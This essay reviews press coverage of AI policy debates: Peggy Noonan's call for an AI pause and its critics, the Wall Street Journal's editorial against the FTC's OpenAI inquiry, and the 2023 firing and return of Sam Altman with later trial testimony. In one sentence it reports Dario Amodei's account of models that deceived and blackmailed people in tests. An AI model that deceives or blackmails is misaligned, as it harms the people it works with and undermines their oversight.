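She also says little about the companies that mattered most that spring. She mentions Microsoft only because of Bing, and never mentions OpenAI, whose GPT-4 the letter used as its threshold. Meta's conduct over Instagram is relevant because it shows how a large company can behave when making a product safer means losing users, but it reveals little about what OpenAI was doing.

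Noonan wants to pause "AI's development", which could include a hospital's software for reading scans. The letter at least set a threshold, although it did not say how anyone would measure a system's power. Noonan also does not name a body that would impose the pause, or say what should happen if China declined to attend her congress. Yudkowsky addressed enforcement in the Time article of the same week, saying governments should be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Most readers found this alarming, but a ban on something that rich states and companies badly want needs some means of coercion.

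Her best point is that a few unelected executives were making choices that might affect everyone. That objection would hold even if the founders were admirable. Events after the letter also gave her some support. No leading lab announced a pause in response, and Musk, who had signed it, unveiled his own AI company in July.

### Replies to the pause

*Stop the AI Pause* makes a better case against a pause than most. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published it within about a week of the letter. Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, who wrote it, had just served together on the US Chamber of Commerce's AI commission. They argued that delay would also harm people. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic had told them about AI that helps detect strokes and cancers early, and about possible treatments for Alzheimer's disease. AI might also make fission reactors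 more efficient and help engineers control fusion. A pause could postpone all of this.

They thought AI was already subject to civil rights law, consumer protection law and the power to recall defective products. Courts could also adapt the common law, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had issued a framework for managing AI risks in January. They wanted regulators to develop new tools as actual problems arose. Finally, they argued that a halt by democracies alone would help China. The Soviet Union had ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with its programme, and they expected authoritarian states to treat an AI pause the same way.

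The medical argument is a stronger objection to Noonan's proposal than to the letter. A tool that spots strokes does not need a model more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter's signatories had said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. Noonan's pause was broader and several times longer. The point about China is stronger against both proposals, since a pause that nobody can verify mostly restrains the people who keep their word. Still, the Soviet example shows the weakness of an agreement without inspections, which is a reason to want inspections. Waiting for actual problems is a sensible policy for most products but a bad one for the danger Hinton had in mind, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

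RealClearMarkets' *Contra Peggy Noonan, There Are No Business "Gods"* (2023) replied more directly to Noonan's view of Silicon Valley's power, arguing that success there does not last. When Apple went public in 1980, it had the biggest share offering since Ford's, but less than 17 years later it was close to bankruptcy. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks today's giants will rule forever. It does not address Noonan's fear of what they might release in the meantime, and competition from newcomers tends to make companies hurry.

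### The editorial board and Lina Khan

In July 2023 it emerged that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI. Hamilton (2023) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC* that the agency was looking at whether the company had broken consumer law by scraping public data and publishing false information. The FTC had sent OpenAI a 20-page civil investigative demand, a legal order to answer questions and hand over documents.

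The editorial board responded a day after the news broke with "Lina Khan's Artificial Intelligence", named after the FTC's chair. The board focused on the part of the inquiry about false and possibly defamatory statements that ChatGPT made about people. It asked whether, if the FTC could police those, the same standard would apply to what The New York Times or ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, wrote about certain people. It called regulating AI "a question for Congress." The law professor Edward Lee quoted and analysed the editorial on his blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

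Lee explained that Section 5 of the FTC Act lets the agency act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company made a representation that was likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably and that was material, meaning it mattered to their decisions. Unfairness is harder to prove. Since 1994 the agency has had to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

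On this reading, the comparison with newspapers mostly fails. The FTC could ask whether OpenAI had misled its customers about how often ChatGPT makes things up, much as it might ask a carmaker about its brakes. It would not need to claim that a falsehood about a person was itself illegal. More than a dozen of the agency's questions dealt with privacy and data security, where its authority was well established. In 2019 it had fined Facebook $5 billion in a case about deceptive privacy practices. Lee noted that this part of the OpenAI inquiry had not drawn the same complaints of overreach.

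Khan had helped the board's argument, though, by telling Congress that week that the agency had heard about "libel, defamatory statements, flatly untrue things", which she called the type of fraud and deception that concerned it. Libel and consumer deception are different wrongs. A person defamed by a chatbot can sue, as Mark Walters of Georgia had already done after ChatGPT produced false claims about him for a journalist. Reason's *The A.I. Defamation Cases Are Here* called his suit the first of its kind. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT showed users warnings that it could be wrong. Those warnings would also have made it harder for the FTC to win a deception case.

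The Washington Examiner's *FTC threatens innovation and free speech with OpenAI investigation* took the free-speech objection further, arguing that the First Amendment seems to protect ChatGPT's output and that companies would hold back products if they feared punishment under rules written afterwards. The article quotes Khan's answer that there is "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

That is close to what Orrell, Thierer and Meserole had told supporters of a pause in the spring, when they listed consumer protection law among the reasons no halt was necessary. Opponents of new AI rules are in an awkward position if an agency that applies the old ones must also stop and wait for Congress. Congress had passed no general AI law by the time Khan left office in January 2025. The board did not write the R Street piece and need not defend it, but following both arguments would have left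 OpenAI with very little supervision.

The board already had a low opinion of Khan. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, counted a Journal attack on her every 11 days, according to Truthdig's *WSJ Attacks Lina Khan Every 11 Days Since FTC Appointment*. That comes to about 66 items over two years. The count predates the July editorial on OpenAI, since a newsletter from FAIR, a left-leaning media watchdog, cites it in connection with FAIR's own article of 23 June 2023. The total includes sentence-long swipes and at least one op-ed, the people counting were on Khan's side, and many of the pieces may have been justified. But the July editorial looks less like a considered position on AI when it follows "Lina Khan's Power Grab at the FTC" and "The Many Abuses of Lina Khan's FTC".

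The FTC brought no public charges against OpenAI from the inquiry while Khan was chair. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. But that September, under a Republican chairman, the agency ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions.

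One editorial about one agency is weak evidence that the board was sceptical of AI regulation in general. The board disputed Khan's authority to act under an existing law, and someone who believes that Congress should decide can favour a strict new law or none. The July editorial also does not show what the board thought of larger efforts to regulate AI that year. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported that Altman had asked the Senate in May for a new agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could withdraw the licence. Biden's executive order of October required companies to share the results of AI tests with the government. In December the European Union agreed on its AI Act, which Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, called the first comprehensive set of rules for the industry.

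Other people's objections cannot fill this gap. The Washington Times (2023) reported that free-market advocates immediately attacked Biden's order. In early 2024, the Journal's Greg Ip wrote a column, also published in the Greek newspaper To Vima, that treated the AI Act as another case of Europe leading the world only in regulation. That signed column represents Ip's own view.

### Noonan in 2026

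Noonan has kept writing about AI, with less confidence that anyone can stop it. In *Brace Yourself for the AI Tsunami* (February 2026), she compared the public to people on a beach watching a huge wave approach, unsure which way to run. She had been reading a 19,000-word essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who described models that deceived and blackmailed in tests and said that biological weapons worried him most. She was grateful for the facts but suspicious of the motive, writing that AI executives are good at "the warning that offloads responsibility".

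In the column, she does not repeat her call for a pause. In 2023 she wrote that AI would be as good or bad as its creators. She now wonders whether the creators are in control at all, a question she passed over then, and describes her mood as "resigned terror".

By the autumn some of those creators were calling for the industry to slow down. In *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic*, Bryant (2026) lists September's warnings, including Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and a speech by Altman to the UN Security Council. Altman mentioned estimates of the risk of catastrophe ranging from 0.1% to 12% and said, "None of these levels are remotely acceptable."

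Noonan was not persuaded. In her column of 15 October, she asked what AI had been invented to do, and answered that people built it because they could. She accepted that the benefits were real, but thought the builders were driven by a hunger for wealth and power and by a scientist's pleasure in solving a hard problem. Three weeks later, in a column on the midterm elections, she listed AI among the things that filled voters with dread. Her account of the builders' motives may well be right, and it is compatible with their appeals for a slowdown. A company that wants to win has good reason not to slow down alone, but much less reason to object if a government also slows its rivals.

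## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

At noon on Friday 17 November 2023, Ilya Sutskever told Sam Altman on a video call that OpenAI's board was firing him. Four of the six directors had agreed to it: Sutskever, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Tasha McCauley of the Rand Corporation, and Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he quit the company. In public they said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. On Sunday, after a weekend of talks about bringing Altman back, the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed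 them. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. OpenAI announced a deal late on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, with two new directors: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

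### The first weekend

The Journal reported much more that weekend about who wanted Altman back than about why he had been fired. In *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*, Keach Hagey, Berber Jin and Deepa Seetharaman reported that Microsoft and Thrive Capital were helping to organise his return, and that he wanted a new board if he came back. They wrote that the exact reason for the firing "couldn't be determined". The closest they came to an explanation was to describe several weeks of tension over the rapid growth of OpenAI's commercial products, which some directors thought violated its charter.

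On Sunday the reporters added an account from a person familiar with the board, who stood by the complaint about candour. This person said that trust had eroded over time, with no single incident to blame, but declined to give examples. That turned out to be the best explanation in the story. In May 2026 Toner told a jury that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", as Newsday reported. The reporters had good reason to be cautious about an unnamed source who wouldn't give an example, though they had some support for the account from outside the board. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had told staff on Saturday that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's safety practices, and called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

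Hagey, Seetharaman and Jin (2023) then drew on interviews with more than a dozen insiders to reconstruct the weekend in *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Wild Ouster From OpenAI*, also published as "Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman's Showdown at OpenAI". As people familiar with OpenAI's executives remembered it, the executives pressed the directors for about 40 minutes on a Friday afternoon call to say what Altman had lied about. The directors refused, citing legal reasons. A few hours later, they said that Altman had been so deft that they could not give a specific example.

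People familiar with the board's thinking told the Journal that the directors had come to feel they had to double-check nearly everything Altman said. His growing list of outside AI ventures also worried them, because they did not know how those ventures might use OpenAI's technology. In a memo to staff, the board denied that it had fired Altman over product safety, the pace of development or money. The Journal also explained how four directors had come to form a majority. Three others had left during the year, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI's for-profit arm, and nobody had replaced them.

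Most of the vivid detail in the reconstruction comes from Altman's side. It includes his calls with Satya Nadella, what he told his friends, and the scene at his house in San Francisco, where Murati and other executives gathered on Saturday to plot his return. The case for firing him takes up a few general sentences, because the directors had decided to say almost nothing. The account of events holds up well, but its treatment of motives leans towards Altman.

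Toner came off worst. According to the reconstruction, when executives warned the directors that the company might collapse, she replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." On its own, the remark makes her sound ready to destroy OpenAI on principle. In December she told the Journal that she had been answering a company lawyer, who claimed that the directors would breach their legal duties if they did not resign at once. She said she took this as an "intimidation tactic" and meant that OpenAI's survival was not, by definition, necessary to its mission of ensuring that AI benefits humanity. This is a reasonable reading of a nonprofit director's duties, but the remark was still an alarming thing to say to people whose jobs were at stake.

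Altman's defenders told the reporters that the board's explanation baffled them, but Altman himself was probably less baffled. The Journal reported a month later that when Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, asked him that Friday what had happened, he guessed that the cause was a quarrel with Toner or complaints from Sutskever. Both were good guesses, and if the Journal had been able to print them that weekend, speculation about a secret scandal or a dangerous discovery would have had less chance to spread.

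The employees who signed the letter against the directors also had money at stake, because the firing had put on hold a tender offer in which they were due to sell shares. The reconstruction mentioned the stalled deal but didn't connect it to the letter. Hagey made the connection in January, in the last episode of The Wall Street Journal's *Artificial*, a podcast series about OpenAI. She first cited the employees' admiration for Altman, then added that they were "all about to become very rich". Nobody can say how many signed for which reason. Microsoft's job offer also made threatening to leave much less risky.

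### Effective altruism and Q*

On 22 November, the day Altman returned, the Journal published a more ambitious explanation. *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023) put effective altruism at the centre of the story. This movement tries to do the most good with given resources, and part of it treats an AI catastrophe as a leading concern. In the full headline, the belief also "Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI".

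The Journal had evidence connecting board members to effective altruism. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, which also funded her research centre, and McCauley had ties to organisations that promoted it. In October Toner had co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for holding back its chatbot, Claude, and so avoiding the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. Two days before the firing, OpenAI executives worried in a Slack channel that included Sutskever that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", and one wrote that the company needed more distance from the movement. The association was embarrassing because Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous adherent, had just been convicted of fraud after a highly public trial.

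Altman thought that people overly concerned with safety had taken over his board. Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, had put in $50 million. His opinion piece for the technology news site The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. He told the Journal's podcast that he had decided within 24 hours, while the board was explaining nothing, that "a kooky board" was "doing kooky things".

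These connections involve only two of the directors and don't show why four voted to fire Altman. In early October, weeks before the Slack discussion, Sutskever had recommended firing Altman, and his complaints were about how Altman treated colleagues. The Journal reported no ties between D'Angelo and the movement. Toner had been an active member but was distancing herself from it. Shear's appointment fits the theory, since he had publicly favoured developing AI more slowly, but he too denied that a disagreement over safety had led to the firing.

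Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI 12 Battle of the Board Redux*, calls the effective altruism story "entirely false" and says that Altman's allies spread it. Zvi Mowshowitz fears an AI catastrophe himself and has his own reasons to want the movement cleared. But he accepts, plausibly, that Altman's worry about effective altruists helped motivate his attempt to remove Toner. According to The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, Hagey later reported that the investor Peter Thiel had used a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the firing to warn Altman about the movement's influence. Effective altruism may therefore have contributed to the crisis after all, mainly because Altman and his friends feared it.

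Reuters published a rival explanation on the same day as McMillan and Seetharaman's article. Its sources said several OpenAI researchers had written to the directors about a powerful discovery that might threaten humanity, and that the letter was one of several grievances behind the firing. The sources connected it with a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), whose model could solve grade-school math problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge soon quoted a person who said the board had never received one.

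Q* was a real project, and OpenAI's later reasoning models grew out of it, but the theory that it led to the firing has held up poorly. It contradicts the board's memo, and Toner's later accounts are about Altman's honesty. The theory was appealing because a secret breakthrough would have been as dramatic as the firing itself, and a week later Elon Musk guessed publicly that OpenAI had found something dangerous. McMillan and Seetharaman at least had documented connections to work from. Still, both stories led readers to think the firing was about the fate of humanity, when the directors were mostly complaining that they could not believe what Altman told them.

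### The December reporting

The Journal's account became much better after the crisis, when people on the board's side began to talk. Bobrowsky (2023) interviewed Toner in *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. Toner said the directors had acted because they did not trust Altman, not because of safety concerns. She saw no conflict between this and the board's duty to make sure that OpenAI built AI responsibly. Her point is fair, since the directors relied on Altman to tell them whether products had passed their safety checks.

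Toner would not discuss her dealings with Altman, so the Journal relied on unnamed people for its account of their quarrel. According to the full article, which the Australian site Kanebridge News reprinted, Altman told Toner that her paper had harmed OpenAI, then approached other directors one by one to argue for her removal. When some of them compared their conversations with him, they concluded that he had given one director the misleading impression that another wanted Toner removed.

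Altman had reason to object to the paper. Futurism, citing The New York Times, quotes an email in which he complained that Toner had put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Many chief executives would have been angry, and Toner herself told the board that she wished she had phrased things better. But if Altman misled one director about another, none of this excuses it, because a board can only supervise a chief executive if its members can trust what he tells them about each other.

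Around Christmas the Journal published its fullest account, *Sam Altman’s Knack for Dodging Bullets*, based on interviews with dozens of people. It reported that Sutskever had brought some of his fellow directors roughly 20 examples of Altman misleading OpenAI's executives over the years. Sutskever was upset that Altman had promoted another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, to director of research. In the podcast, Seetharaman explained that Altman had earlier promised to let Sutskever set the company's research direction. Sutskever thought Altman habitually set employees against one another by promising the same thing to two people. McCauley was also aggrieved because Altman had told her during the pandemic that he needed to know whenever directors spoke to employees. Some on the board saw this as an attempt to limit their power.

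At about the same time, some senior executives took similar complaints to the independent directors, and some were thinking of leaving. The article did not name them, and it quoted an OpenAI spokeswoman who said that the senior leadership had unanimously asked for Altman's return. More than a year later, Hagey explained how both accounts could be true.

### Loopt and Y Combinator

The Journal also looked for the same trouble earlier in Altman's career. At Loopt, the start-up he left Stanford to run, which let people see their friends on a map, a group of senior employees twice urged the board to fire him for behaviour they called deceptive and chaotic. They complained that he took engineers off the main product to build a gay dating app, and that he sometimes told untruths, some so minor that one person compared them to paper cuts. Mark Jacobstein, Loopt's chief operating officer, said on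 the record that when Altman imagines something to be true, "it sort of becomes true in his head". Jacobstein considered this an extraordinary gift in an ambitious entrepreneur, though one that could make people uncomfortable.

Altman began running Y Combinator in 2014. Partners said he put his own projects, including OpenAI, ahead of the job, and the firm's leaders asked him to resign in 2019. He had also stopped other partners from running their own investment funds while keeping his own. When he left, he announced in a blog post that he would become the firm's chairman. The partners had never agreed to this, and the announcement later disappeared from the post.

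Altman has answers to some of these complaints. People familiar with his thinking told the Journal that he remembered no complaints at Loopt beyond the usual annual review. Loopt's directors, who heard the accusations directly, kept him until the company's sale in 2012. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator with Jessica Livingston, now his wife, told the reporters that it was wrong to call Altman's departure a firing because he had immediately agreed to leave. In May 2024 Graham wrote on X that they had only asked Altman to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. The Loopt complaints resemble the OpenAI directors' allegations more closely than those from Y Combinator, which are largely about Altman's absence.

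When the podcast's host asked Toner in January why the board had fired Altman, she said she had little to add and pointed to press reports of "manipulative and power hungry behavior" in his previous jobs. The Journal had published one of those reports the month before, based largely on unnamed people's accounts. A listener could mistake Toner's answer for independent confirmation of the Journal's reporting, but she was citing reports like it.

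### What came out later

Toner was more specific on another podcast in May 2024. She said the directors had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases, outright lying to the board" (*Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*). She also mentioned his undisclosed ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund and false statements about safety procedures. The Journal's 2023 coverage included none of these examples. The ChatGPT example is probably the weakest, because OpenAI released the chatbot as a research preview and few people there expected it to change the company.

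In March 2025 the Journal published an extract from Hagey's book under the title "The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI". In November 2023 the paper had portrayed Murati as one of Altman's supporters, which she was by that weekend, but Hagey revealed that she had also given the directors some of their most detailed evidence against him. Many of Sutskever's examples came with screenshots from her Slack messages. In one, Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers did not think GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the model, needed a review by the joint safety board. The company's top lawyer denied having said so. Hagey also named the people involved in the quarrel over Toner. Altman had told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to go, but McCauley had not said this.

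This also explains much of the silence that had frustrated the Journal's reporters. The directors felt they could not give examples without exposing Murati, and they were counting on her to calm the staff. But as Mowshowitz points out, they did not tell even Murati why they had fired Altman, though they had no need to hide her own evidence from her. The directors had hardly tried to persuade executives and employees, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* attributes their defeat to their failure to win them over.

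Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the rest of Sutskever's complaint in The New Yorker in April 2026. The list of about 20 incidents had become a dossier of about 70 pages, compiled at the board's request from internal messages and other documents. In one passage, Sutskever accuses Altman of "a consistent pattern" of behaviour and lists "Lying" first. In *Artificial*, the Journal had told listeners that it did not know what was on the list. It had correctly reported the complaint's existence and general character, but had made Pachocki's promotion seem more decisive than it was. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Sutskever confirmed that he had gathered evidence against Altman for the directors, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported.

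Murati's recorded testimony confirmed what the Journal had attributed to unnamed executives. She said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The next day jurors watched a former director describe a "toxic culture of lying", Atkins reported in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (2026). Murati and Sutskever have both since founded AI companies, which gives them a reason to think badly of a competitor. But the screenshots date from 2023, when both still worked for Altman and had much to lose by complaining. Sutskever's reversal is a stronger reason to doubt his consistency. He regretted the firing within days, and in December 2023 his lawyer called Altman the right person to lead OpenAI.

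On the stand, Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy business person". He criticised how the directors had handled his removal and put their complaints down to "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That could be true of some of the incidents. A manager who tells each person what they want to hear will mislead people without planning to, and Jacobstein's description of Altman at Loopt fits this quite well. The defence is weaker than it sounds, because a chief executive who misleads the board by habit is as hard to supervise as one who does so on purpose.

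Altman can also point to the review that OpenAI's new directors commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", although the old board had acted within its discretion. OpenAI published a summary, but according to Farrow and Marantz, WilmerHale produced no written report, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed Sutskever's dossier. The jury in Musk's lawsuit found for Altman and OpenAI on 18 May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, so it never had to decide whether Altman had lied to his board.
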